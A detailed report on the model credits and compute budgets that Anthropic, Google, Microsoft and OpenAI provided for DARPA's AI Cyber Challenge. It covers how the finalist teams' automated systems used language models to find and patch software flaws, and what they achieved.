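# AI companies' model access and credits for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

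## What the companies offered and on what terms: the official documents

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition that ran from August 2023 to August 2025. It was run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, with ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. Teams from universities and companies built programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. The contest focused on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers write much of this software, and most commercial products contain some of it. Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed at the start to make their technology and expertise available to the teams.

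DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. *SoK*, a study of the AIxCC final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), points to two differences. The earlier systems worked on compiled programs for a special-purpose operating system, while AIxCC used real open-source projects written in C and Java. AIxCC also gave its teams large language models, which the earlier contestants did not have.

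DARPA announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 and opened the companies' resources to teams on 29 March 2024. The semifinal, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, reduced the field from 42 entrants to seven. The final had three unscored exhibition rounds, starting on 1 April 2025, and one scored round, which opened on 26 June. DARPA named the winners on 8 August 2025.

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set the prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small businesses received $1 million each before the semifinal, based on written proposals. The seven finalists won $2 million each, and the top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H later added $1.4 million for finalists who get their technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on.

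### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and a cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities by itself. Most such systems rely on fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Engineers write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of a larger program. For a library that reads the hidden data in photographs, the harness would only take a string of bytes and pass it to the reading function.

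If an input string makes a function write past the end of its memory and crash, that string is a proof of vulnerability, because anyone can use it to reproduce the crash. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) rules out patches that merely hide a flaw. For example, if a program releases the same piece of memory twice, a system may not "fix" it by deleting every instruction that releases memory. The systems were tested on challenge projects, which were versions of real open-source programs in which the organisers had usually planted flaws.

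Language models can help at each step by pointing to a suspicious function, writing inputs that reach it, and drafting a patch. The companies run their leading models on their own servers, so a cyber reasoning system has to call them through a programming interface, and use is charged by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Model credits prepay for this use. They are counted in dollars at the published price, so a dollar of credit does not necessarily cost the company a dollar to provide.

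### From a promise to an amount

In August 2023, DARPA (2023) announced that the four companies would make their "cutting-edge technology and expertise available to challenge competitors". The White House used almost the same words in a statement that day. Neither specified the dollar value of the companies' contribution, the models they would provide or any limit on use. The White House did give figures for public money, with almost $20 million in prizes and $7 million for small businesses.

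DARPA's rules defined "collaborators" as organisations that had signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the agency, a standard contract for joint work between a federal body and an outside partner. The rules barred collaborators from entering the contest and promised teams equal access to the collaborators' resources, whether or not a team had won small-business money. DARPA did not attach the agreements or state what each company owed under them. When DARPA (2024) announced the small-business winners in March 2024, it again named the four companies as providers of AI without giving amounts.

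Around the time of the semifinal, Google promised each qualifying team $5,000 in Google Cloud credits, up to $1 million in total, in *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. That total would have covered 200 teams, but only 42 entered. Teams could spend the credits on Google's Gemini models or on other eligible cloud services, so the term "model credits" is slightly inexact. The dollar figures for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI come mainly from DARPA's announcements.

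In March 2025, DARPA (2025) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 to each of the seven teams, on top of $5,000 per team for the semifinal. DARPA said the credits were "to support CRS development" (CRS stands for cyber reasoning system). *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, also records $50,000 from each of the three companies.

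The donations for the final therefore total $1.05 million, or $150,000 per finalist. That is about an eighth of the $8.5 million in prizes for the final and under 4% of the $29.5 million in prizes for the whole contest. The semifinal donations are harder to total because DARPA did not state how many teams accepted them. If all 42 entrants took the full amount, each company gave $210,000.

Each of the seven finalists had already won $2 million in the semifinal when it received $150,000 in development credits, and four had also won $1 million as small businesses. A finalist could probably have bought the same model use with its winnings. The $15,000 that the three companies gave each semifinal team may have mattered more to the entrants who had no prize money yet.

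### What Microsoft gave

Published accounts of Microsoft's contribution differ. In March 2025, DARPA listed Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as each giving $5,000 in credits to every semifinal team. Five months later, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) credited only the other three with the $5,000 in model credits and said Microsoft had provided credits for Azure, its cloud computing service, without giving an amount. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* uses the same wording. Press reports gave higher figures. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* says Microsoft and the other three each donated $350,000 in model credits, and Sabin (2025), in the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, put the figure at more than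 $1 million from each of the four.

DARPA's two versions are compatible. The March text refers to "credits" without specifying models, so a gift of $5,000 per team in Azure credits would fit both. It would also fit a competitor's account of the semifinal. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, a blog post by Trail of Bits, a New York security firm that reached the final, lists only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as makers of the permitted models.

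There is fairly strong evidence against the press figures for the final. Neither DARPA text lists Microsoft among the companies that donated $350,000 each, and both credit it with expert advice to organisers and teams. Kim and colleagues, who received the money, also leave Microsoft out. CyberScoop seems to have counted it as a fourth donor. Sabin's figure of "more than $1 million" for each company seems to be the three donors' combined $1.05 million, though it could also come from Google's $1 million ceiling for the semifinal. It is safest to say that Microsoft gave Azure credits for the semifinal, perhaps $5,000 per team, and expertise throughout, with no documented donation of model credits for the final.

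### The terms of the 2024 semifinal

The organisers tightly controlled model use in the semifinal. Each system had four hours per challenge and, according to Trail of Bits, $100 to spend on commercial models. The DARPA guide allowed for at most seven challenge projects, so if each counted as one challenge, a system could spend no more than $700 on models in the whole semifinal. The donated credits were many times larger because teams used them mainly to build and test their systems in the months beforehand.

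The systems had to send every model request through one proxy, a relay server that the organisers ran using the open-source program LiteLLM. It accepted requests in a single format and forwarded them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini or Microsoft's AzureML service. DARPA justified this by the need for transparency and a fair contest, since one relay let the organisers see and compare everyone's use. The systems had no other internet connection and ran on fixed hardware, three server nodes with 64 virtual processors each.

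Teams could use only models on the organisers' list and could not train or adjust their own. DARPA wanted to learn how much the companies' general-purpose models could help find and fix flaws, and custom models would have made that harder to determine. The rule also meant that teams could access language models during the semifinal only through the four companies' services, so the companies' participation mattered more than its dollar value suggests.

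### The terms of the 2025 final

DARPA loosened most of these limits for the final. It set a separate round budget for each of the four rounds, and Kim and colleagues list the amounts per team:

| Round | Opened | Models | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1 | 1 April 2025 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Exhibition 2 | 6 May 2025 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Exhibition 3 | 5 June 2025 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
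| Scored round | 26 June 2025 | $50,000 | $85,000 |

Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenge projects in the scored round, an average of about $940 of model use for each, compared with $100 in the semifinal. Teams could divide the money unevenly. They also had more time, with six hours for a challenge on a single code change and twelve for one on a whole code base, although up to eight challenges could run at once.

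DARPA set out the detailed terms in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide*, issued on 12 March 2025, and in a second version dated 6 June 2025. Both versions valued model use at each provider's public list price and let the providers set rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send per minute. Under both, a system's spending was calculated from the logs it had to keep of its model calls. If a system went over its budget, its later submissions earned nothing.

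The versions differ on how model use was billed. Under version 1, teams opened their own accounts with the model companies, paid for what their systems used during a round, and claimed the cost back from the organisers up to a ceiling. They also had to build their own safeguards against overspending, since the organisers would not stop a system that hit the limit. In version 2, DARPA dropped the reimbursement scheme, and the organisers supplied the API keys, the codes a provider uses to identify which account to charge. Under the written rules, teams therefore had to pay upfront in the April and May exhibition rounds but not in the scored round.

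DARPA began allowing custom models. Teams could train them elsewhere but had to run them on Azure, get approval at least seven days before a round, and publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). DARPA prohibited models that amounted to a lookup table of known flaws. Systems still had no internet access except to the competition's own servers, approved commercial models, and whatever they needed to build and run the challenge code.

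Teams had to obey the companies' terms of service and could not use donated credits or other resources for anything unrelated to AIxCC, almost the same condition as in the semifinal. A team that broke this rule risked disqualification, as well as any penalty in the company's own terms.

Higher rate limits were also a form of support. Kim and colleagues found the ordinary limits at OpenAI and Google sufficient for the scored round, but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's standard top tier allowed 200,000 input tokens per minute (a token is a word or part of one), too few for a system working on several challenges at once. The organisers negotiated higher limits, including 1.5 million per minute for Claude Sonnet 4. The dollar figures for the donations do not include this concession, but without it a team might have been unable to spend all its money for Anthropic's models in time.

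### Who paid for the round budgets

For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 per team in credits for developing the systems. Separately, each system could spend up to $50,000 on all commercial models combined during the scored round. Kim and colleagues list the credits and the spending limit under different headings, and add that teams could exceed their development credits if they paid the difference themselves.

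The documents do not fully establish who paid for the scored round. DARPA stated that the organisers supplied and paid for the round's Azure subscriptions, so Microsoft was a paid supplier for that part of the final. The same guide states that the organisers supplied the model keys, but not who paid for their use. The reimbursement plan in version 1 suggests that the organisers meant to pay from their own funds, and DARPA's announcements link the companies' donations only to development. The companies may still have provided the keys for the scored round free of charge, which would add at most $350,000 to their contribution, the sum of the seven teams' model budgets for that round.

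Announcements and rulebooks record what the companies gave and how much the teams could spend. They cannot show how much of the credit the teams used, on whose models or for which tasks. Actual spending could be much lower than the limit. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven systems together spent $82,000 on models in the scored round, less than a quarter of what their budgets allowed.

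## How the teams used the models: spending records and system designs

### Designing for the semifinal

For the 2024 semifinal, Trail of Bits (2024) designed its system, Buttercup, around the $100 model cap and the four-hour limit for each challenge. Buttercup looked for flaws mainly by fuzzing, which uses no model credits. It used models mainly to write starting inputs for the fuzzers, which saved time, and to draft patches. Because the models' answers were unreliable, Buttercup checked them with conventional tests. It also ranked its leads to spend its model budget on the most promising ones. Trail of Bits believed that looser limits would have let it find deeper flaws.

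Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, had expected the contest to favour language models. Over the winter of 2023–24 it built a system in which models read source code and pointed out flaws. It also began to fine-tune models, or train them further, on past bugs and their fixes. The team moved towards fuzzing after the kick-off event in March 2024, when it learned that every flaw had to come with an input that crashes the program. A model can often spot faulty code, but finding an input that reaches the code is much harder. A fuzzer that finds a bug almost always has such an input already. The team does not mention the $100 cap in its account of the semifinal, and the scoring rules probably shaped its system more than the budget did.

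### Spending in the scored round

The table shows what each finalist's system spent in the scored round of the 2025 final, in thousands of dollars, according to Zhang and colleagues. Teams are listed by final placing.

| Team | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All models | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 20.0 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 73.9 |
| Trail of Bits | 20.6 | 0.6 | – | 21.1 | 18.5 |
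| Theori | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 20.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 7.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 63.2 |
| Shellphish | 2.6 | 0.4 | – | 2.9 | 54.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 1.1 | 38.7 |
| Lacrosse | 0.3 | 0.4 | under 0.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Total | 54.8 | 19.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 | 276.6 |

The seven systems spent about $79,000 of a possible $350,000 on models, or 23%. They used 46% of their Azure money. Roughly 70% of the model spending went to Anthropic, 25% to OpenAI and 6% to Google. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits together accounted for about three-quarters of the Anthropic spending, but five of the seven teams spent more on Anthropic's models than on any other company's. Theori and Lacrosse spent more on OpenAI's.

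DARPA's total for model spending is $82,000, about $3,000 more than the table's. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney counted 1.9 million queries and put combined spending on models and Azure at $359,000. That leaves $277,000 for Azure, which matches the table, so the difference is only in the model spending. Neither source explains it.

Team Atlanta also spent less than $100 on models from xAI, which was not a donor. It had set aside $75 for xAI's Grok model to help judge bug reports. Teams could therefore use models from companies outside the partnership.

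### The jobs given to models

Zhang and colleagues also studied the code that the finalists submitted, which is a better guide than spending to what the models did.

Six of the seven systems used models to write starting inputs for their fuzzers. A fuzzer makes new inputs by altering old ones, so it reaches more code if it starts with inputs in the right format. The model read the harness, identified the required format, and usually wrote a short Python script to generate the inputs. Four systems also used a model later to write inputs for code that the fuzzer had failed to reach.

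Five systems used models to pick out suspect code. They usually combined the models' findings with static analysis, in which conventional tools examine a program without running it. Both methods raise many false alarms, so the systems then had to filter the candidates. Shellphish, a team led by Arizona State University, and Lacrosse, based in Minneapolis, filtered them by a weighted vote among several models and tools.

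Five systems also had agents that tried to build a proof of vulnerability directly. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a code search or a debugger, and uses the result to choose its next step. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish split this task between two agents. One looked for an input that reached the suspect line, and the other adjusted that input until the program crashed. Failed attempts often came close, so the fuzzer could use them as starting points.

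All seven systems used models to write patches. The model received the crash report, searched the code for the cause and wrote a change. The system then compiled the program and ran the crashing input again. Every system except 42-b3yond-6ug's also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the system gave the model details of the failure, and the model tried again. For at least some patches, Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish also had a model assess whether the change fixed the underlying fault. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse would also patch a flaw that they could not trigger, but they delayed those submissions because teams lost points for wrong patches.

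The organisers also sent out 13 static-analysis reports, five of them false, for the systems to accept or reject. Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse relied mainly on a model to assess the reports. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits accepted a report only if it matched a crash that their systems had found.

### Team Atlanta: many methods at once

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, had one subsystem for finding flaws in C programs, another for Java programs and a third for both. The team had separate groups build them with different methods, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. For example, the C subsystem heavily modified programs as it compiled them and used models lightly, while the subsystem for both languages left the compiled programs mostly unchanged and used models for many more tasks.

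Atlantis also gave models different amounts of freedom. Some only helped a conventional tool, for instance by suggesting inputs to a fuzzer. Others guessed details such as the input format, and a wrong guess wasted time but did no other harm. A few agents explored the code by themselves and tried to write inputs that would crash it.

Atlantis had eight patching agents, six built by the team and two existing open-source ones. It stopped as soon as any agent produced a valid patch. The team found that small models such as GPT-4o mini often did better than larger ones. It also fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to choose which pieces of code to show a patching agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, no other finalist used a fine-tuned model in the scored round.

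According to Kim and colleagues, Atlantis automatically set a budget for each new challenge based on the money left and the number of challenges still to come. The team reserved $500 for judging static-analysis reports over the whole round. A quarter of the rest went to patching and three-quarters to finding flaws. Each subsystem had its own access key with a spending limit, and unspent money went to later challenges.

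Carney listed Team Atlanta's three most-used models as o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, all made by OpenAI. The team's *Atlantis Infrastructure* notes that this ranking is by number of requests. Anthropic received 68% of the team's model spending and OpenAI 22%. If most of the requests went to OpenAI, the average request to an Anthropic model cost more than three times as much as one to an OpenAI model.

The team had budgeted about $21,900 for Anthropic's models, $20,100 for OpenAI's and $7,900 for Google's. It spent 91% of the Anthropic budget but only about a third of each of the other two.

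Trail of Bits and the team behind Atlantis spent almost the same amount on Anthropic's models, so their use of models may have been more alike than Kim and colleagues' comparison suggests. This weakens the explanation that Atlantis benefited from more powerful models than Trail of Bits used. Kim and colleagues name the models to which each team sent the most requests: o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3 for Atlantis, and Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of GPT-4.1 for Trail of Bits.

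### Trail of Bits: cheaper models for narrow tasks

Trail of Bits rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch for the final but kept its basic approach. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), a conference talk by the team, describes breaking the problem into parts and using a model only where conventional tools do badly.

Buttercup ran standard fuzzers and used models to support them in three ways. A model wrote the first inputs for each harness. It also wrote inputs aimed at particular functions, so that the fuzzer would reach more of the code. The third use was to search for flaws directly, by generating hypotheses about possible bugs and testing them until an input crashed the program. This search was the most expensive of the three.

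The patching component was less than 6,000 lines of Python. It divided the work among agents acting as software engineer, security engineer and quality engineer. The program mostly fixed the order in which agents handed off work, which gave the team more control than letting the agents decide. Zhang and colleagues add that the team avoided expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-priced ones were good enough for well-defined tasks.

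Buttercup used these cheaper models heavily. Kim and colleagues count 614,000 requests and 12.8 billion input tokens, about three times as many tokens as Atlantis used. Trail of Bits was the only finalist to spend more on models than on Azure. The team preferred OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for patching, but about 98% of its model spending went to Anthropic, so it probably spent most of its model budget on finding flaws and very little on patching.

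### Theori: agents in the lead

Theori, a security company based in Austin, Texas, designed its system, RoboDuck, to find, prove and repair flaws with agents alone. Fuzzing was a backup. One of the reasons Theori (2025) gave for this choice was that such a system would improve by itself as the companies released better models.

RoboDuck first collected possible flaws. Some came from Infer, a static-analysis tool, and about 99.9% of these were false alarms. Others came from models that read the code one function at a time or in chunks of several files.

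A model then rated each report as "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck used the probability that the model gave to each word to score the reports from 0 to 1, so that it could rank them. The rating cost about $0.001 per report. An agent then examined the top fifth more closely, at about $0.50 each, within a budget cap for the task. For 10,000 reports, the rating would cost $10 and the closer examination $1,000, compared with $5,000 for sending every report to the agent.

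Reports that passed went to two agents at the same time, one to write a patch and one to build a proof of vulnerability. The proof-building agent could not read the source code or run the debugger. It sent questions to other agents that could, which kept long stretches of code and debugger output out of its context. Another agent wrote a function that turned meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the exact bytes the harness expected. RoboDuck ran the proof-building agent on three models in parallel (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3) and stopped the others once one succeeded. This cost more but saved time, and the scoring rewarded speed without penalizing spending.

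Most of Theori's agents had a small set of purpose-built tools instead of a general command line. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that searches the Linux source code for the word "main" and gets back 9 megabytes of text, far more than a model can take in. Theori's search tool would instead return an error with an instruction to narrow the search. The company spent more time choosing and refining these tools than on any other part of building the agents.

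All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, a team led by Texas A&M University, also built its system around models, but with a simpler structure. In a paper of the same name, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe 23 model-based strategies, 10 for proving flaws and 13 for patching, each running as a separate process. The system ran them in parallel on about 100 virtual machines, which helps explain its large Azure bill. AI also wrote over 90% of the system's own code, according to Zhang and colleagues. The team did that work before the scored round, so the spending figures do not include it.

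### Why so much money went unspent

No team used its full budget for models or for Azure. Saving money earned no points, so thrift is unlikely to be the main reason for the underspending. The penalty for overspending gave teams some reason to stay well below the limit.

Technical failures explain part of the gap. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and crashed, and the system did no useful work afterwards. Shellphish had apparently planned to spend much more than it did, but it spent less than 6% of its model budget and later reported that it had configured that budget incorrectly. Trail of Bits guessed in *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews before the results, that one Shellphish tool took a sizable part of the team's model budget. That tool used models to write and revise grammars, which are formal descriptions of an input format.

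Trail of Bits and Theori also stopped scoring partway through the round. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, because its compiled files needed about 1 terabyte of disk space. Both teams would probably have spent more if their systems had kept working.

42-b3yond-6ug, a team led by Northwestern University, spent little partly because of how it designed its system. lkmidas, a core member, says in *Two-year Recap* that the team put stability ahead of new ideas. Its system had failed completely on one or two challenges in the semifinal. For the final, the team stayed with fuzzing and used models only for a few jobs, mainly writing fuzzer inputs and patches. It spent $1,100 on models and $38,700 on Azure.

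Team Atlanta set out to use its whole budget but spent only 59% of its budget for models. Slow testing may be part of the reason. Testing a patch on a large program can take ten minutes or even hours, so the team limited the number of patching agents it ran. The team's system, Atlantis, also failed without warning on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents.

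### Rate limits and refusals

Several teams had trouble getting answers from the models quickly enough. In the second exhibition round, 42-b3yond-6ug hit rate limits in both its patching and its input-writing components, and had to plan more carefully how many copies of each to run at once. Team Atlanta ran into token limits, daily quotas and unexplained outages during the exhibition rounds. While developing Atlantis, it also often had to restart its own relay server, which could not keep up with requests.

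Sheng and colleagues found existing relay software unreliable under this kind of load and wrote their own. If a model failed or was overloaded, their system sent the request to the next on a list that included models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For a team with such a fallback, access to three companies' models was more useful than the same amount of credit with one.

None of these accounts mentions a model refusing a security task, even though the teams were asking for inputs that crash real programs. Theori does report a different problem with o4-mini, which occasionally kept working after it had enough information to answer. Theori's engineers added a message telling the model to finish.

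### Gaps in the records

The spending figures cover only the scored round. They are hard to connect to particular jobs because the teams chose which activity logs to send to the organisers, and server problems cut short some of Team Atlanta's logs. The queries that Kim and colleagues list for the seven teams add up to about 2.03 million, while DARPA's figure is 1.9 million. But the two totals for model spending differ by only about 4%, so the broad split between the companies is probably right.

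Much less is known about the development credits, which were worth $150,000 per finalist, while model spending in the scored round averaged about $11,000. According to *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*, a page from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Shellphish used 10 billion OpenAI tokens to develop its system. That is about twice the number that Kim and colleagues record for it from all providers in the scored round. The page does not establish whether the donated credits paid for the development tokens.

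Team Atlanta prepared more than 50 test challenges and ran Atlantis through four full practice rounds of its own, in addition to the organisers' three. It also checked the models' performance daily. The companies' credits could have paid for much of this work, but the team has not published what it cost.

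## What the systems found and fixed: competition results and laboratory re-runs

### The 2024 semifinal

DARPA based the semifinal on five widely used programs: the Linux kernel, the Jenkins automation server, the Nginx web server, the SQLite database and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. For each flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability and identify the code change that introduced it before it could submit a patch. A system that was good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them therefore scored little.

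Sources differ slightly on the size of the field. DARPA (2024) reported nearly 40 systems, and The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* gives 39 teams. Later accounts, including Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, give 42. The higher figure may include entries that never ran.

Together the systems found 22 of the 59 synthetic vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%), 11 of them in C programs and four in Java. These totals count a flaw if any system found it, so a typical system found and patched far fewer. One team also found a real flaw in SQLite. To reach the final, a team needed to find only two vulnerabilities of different classes, according to AIxCC's results page.

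DARPA reported that the systems found vulnerabilities in all five projects and produced patches in four. The project without a patch was probably Linux, since Team Atlanta believed no system had worked properly on it. The team had spent most of its engineering effort on Linux. It also had a patch rejected that stopped the crash and passed the public tests but failed the organisers' private tests.

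### The 2025 final

The scored round ran for about 143 hours and had 48 scored challenge projects. Five more had no harness and earned no points, so some sources give 53. The projects ranged in size from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The systems had to examine a single code change in 32 of the scored projects and a whole code base in the other 16. Eight contained no planted flaw and gave the systems a chance to find real ones.

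The organisers counted 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Zhang and colleagues say a few of these were real flaws discovered while the organisers were building the challenges. The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43.

In the final, the systems patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. DARPA mistakenly described the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified". In the semifinal, the systems patched 25% of the planted vulnerabilities and 68% of those they found. The systems therefore improved much more at finding vulnerabilities than at patching the ones they had found.

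Early reports give lower success rates for the final, with 77% of planted flaws found and 61% patched, because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. It later corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note and left the numbers found and patched unchanged. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the results, still used the old total in September 2025.

Better models were only one of the differences between the two rounds. The finalists had worked for another year, and they had more time per challenge and much larger budgets. The organisers also switched to the project format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, which saved teams a lot of engineering. A system could also now earn points for patching a flaw it had not itself proved.

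### Counting the real-world vulnerabilities

In August 2025 DARPA reported 18 real-world vulnerabilities, six in C and 12 in Java. Teams had patched 11 of them, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched, in ten projects. Neither Carney nor Zhang and colleagues explain the difference, but it probably comes from timing. When Carney presented the 18, he said more information would follow once the flaws had been reported to the software's maintainers, while Zhang and colleagues worked later from the full competition database.

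Woeste gives a third figure, 27, for the issues that the security firm Ada Logics could reproduce when it checked the findings for disclosure. All three counts support DARPA's statement that the systems found flaws nobody had planted, and every finalist found at least one.

### Scoring and ranking

Under DARPA's rules for the final, a proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a static-analysis report up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system could also earn up to 7 points for a bundle, which linked at least two of a proof, a patch and a report for the same flaw, but it lost points if a link was wrong.

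For each challenge, the organisers then multiplied the system's points by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total of accurate and inaccurate ones. If half were accurate, the multiplier was 1 − 0.5^4 = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%. At r = 0.4, it was 1 − 0.6^4 = 0.8704, a loss of about 13%. The penalty was therefore small for a fair amount of guessing but large when inaccurate submissions far outnumbered accurate ones.

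The table combines Carney's scoreboard with the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report. The four middle columns are points before the penalty.

| Team | Finding | Patching | Report verdicts | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
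| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0 before penalties. But only about 20 of the 63 patches that counted towards Theori's accuracy were correct, and it finished 8.7 points behind, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Most of its bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so the fault may have been in how the system screened out duplicates rather than in its ability to write patches.

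Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the spread in scores to stability. Trail of Bits stopped scoring after the third of the round's seven phases and Theori after the fourth. Many of the flaws in the later phases were easy to find by fuzzing, since the organisers had included them mainly to test patching. Team Atlanta's system was still running and scored points for these flaws. The team also lost the fewest points relative to its total among the top four.

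42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws but very little for patching, because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, said on the DARPA podcast that the scoreboard reflected the systems' performance in the competition but not their potential. The ranking is a better guide to which systems kept running for six days without human help than to which made the best use of language models.

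### What the $152 figure counts

DARPA announced that the teams spent about $152 per competition task. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) repeated the figure and called it far below the cost of human labour. Carney's slide defined it more narrowly as the cost of a "task success", meaning a proof, a patch, a report verdict or a bundle. By that definition, a system that proved a flaw, patched it and linked the two in a bundle would have three successes for one vulnerability.

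DARPA's figure of $152 per success is hard to reproduce. At that rate, the teams' total spending of $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. The accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have included duplicates; Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Or it may have counted only the $82,000 spent on models, which would pay for about 540 successes at $152 each, much closer to 430.

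The cost per vulnerability is more useful to someone who wants secure software. Total spending works out to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched. Including the 25 real-world vulnerabilities and their 12 patches lowers these figures to about $4,500 and $6,500.

These averages overstate what one system would cost, because seven teams were each paying to search for the same flaws. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that its system found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. It spent $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found and $2,100 per flaw patched. Theori spent roughly $900 per flaw found and $1,600 per flaw patched, and Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 and $3,300.

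DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But bounties are for real flaws in software that is in use, and most of the contest's flaws were planted. The contest figures also leave out two years of salaries, the development credits and the work of writing harnesses. A few thousand dollars per patched flaw is still cheap for security work, but it is more than ten times the $152 that DARPA advertised.

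### How much fuzzing could find by itself

Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the planted flaws after the contest to find out how hard the flaws were. They had a stake in the result. The lead authors were from Georgia Tech, and Taesoo Kim, who directed the study, led Team Atlanta, which also helped to fund the work. Other authors belonged to Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse or worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. But these ties gave the study access to the competition database, and its finding that simple tools could do much of the job is unflattering to the teams.

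The first re-run used ordinary fuzzers working in parallel and sharing their inputs, with no language model. The researchers ran them three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, so more than half could be found without AI.

The contest systems together found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of these. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges based on a single code change, where a model could read the change and write an input aimed at it. Other flaws were triggered only by inputs that random changes almost never produce. For example, some needed a valid spreadsheet or PDF file with a particular structure, and others needed text that matched a pattern or compressed data.

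Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage. Their best evidence is Fuzzing Brain, which added only model-based methods to ordinary parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzers had missed. But the researchers acknowledge that fuzzing alone could have found some of the 22 with a longer run, a different fuzzer or better starting inputs.

The systems also missed flaws that fuzzing could find, mostly for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, so this one was valid proof of the flaw, but systems that tested it only once discarded it.

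### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The researchers tested two agents on patching, without the contest's time pressure. MultiRetrieval, a fairly simple agent from Team Atlanta's system, correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, fixed 33. Between them they fixed 36, mostly standard cases such as a missing length check, where the crash report points almost directly to the faulty line.

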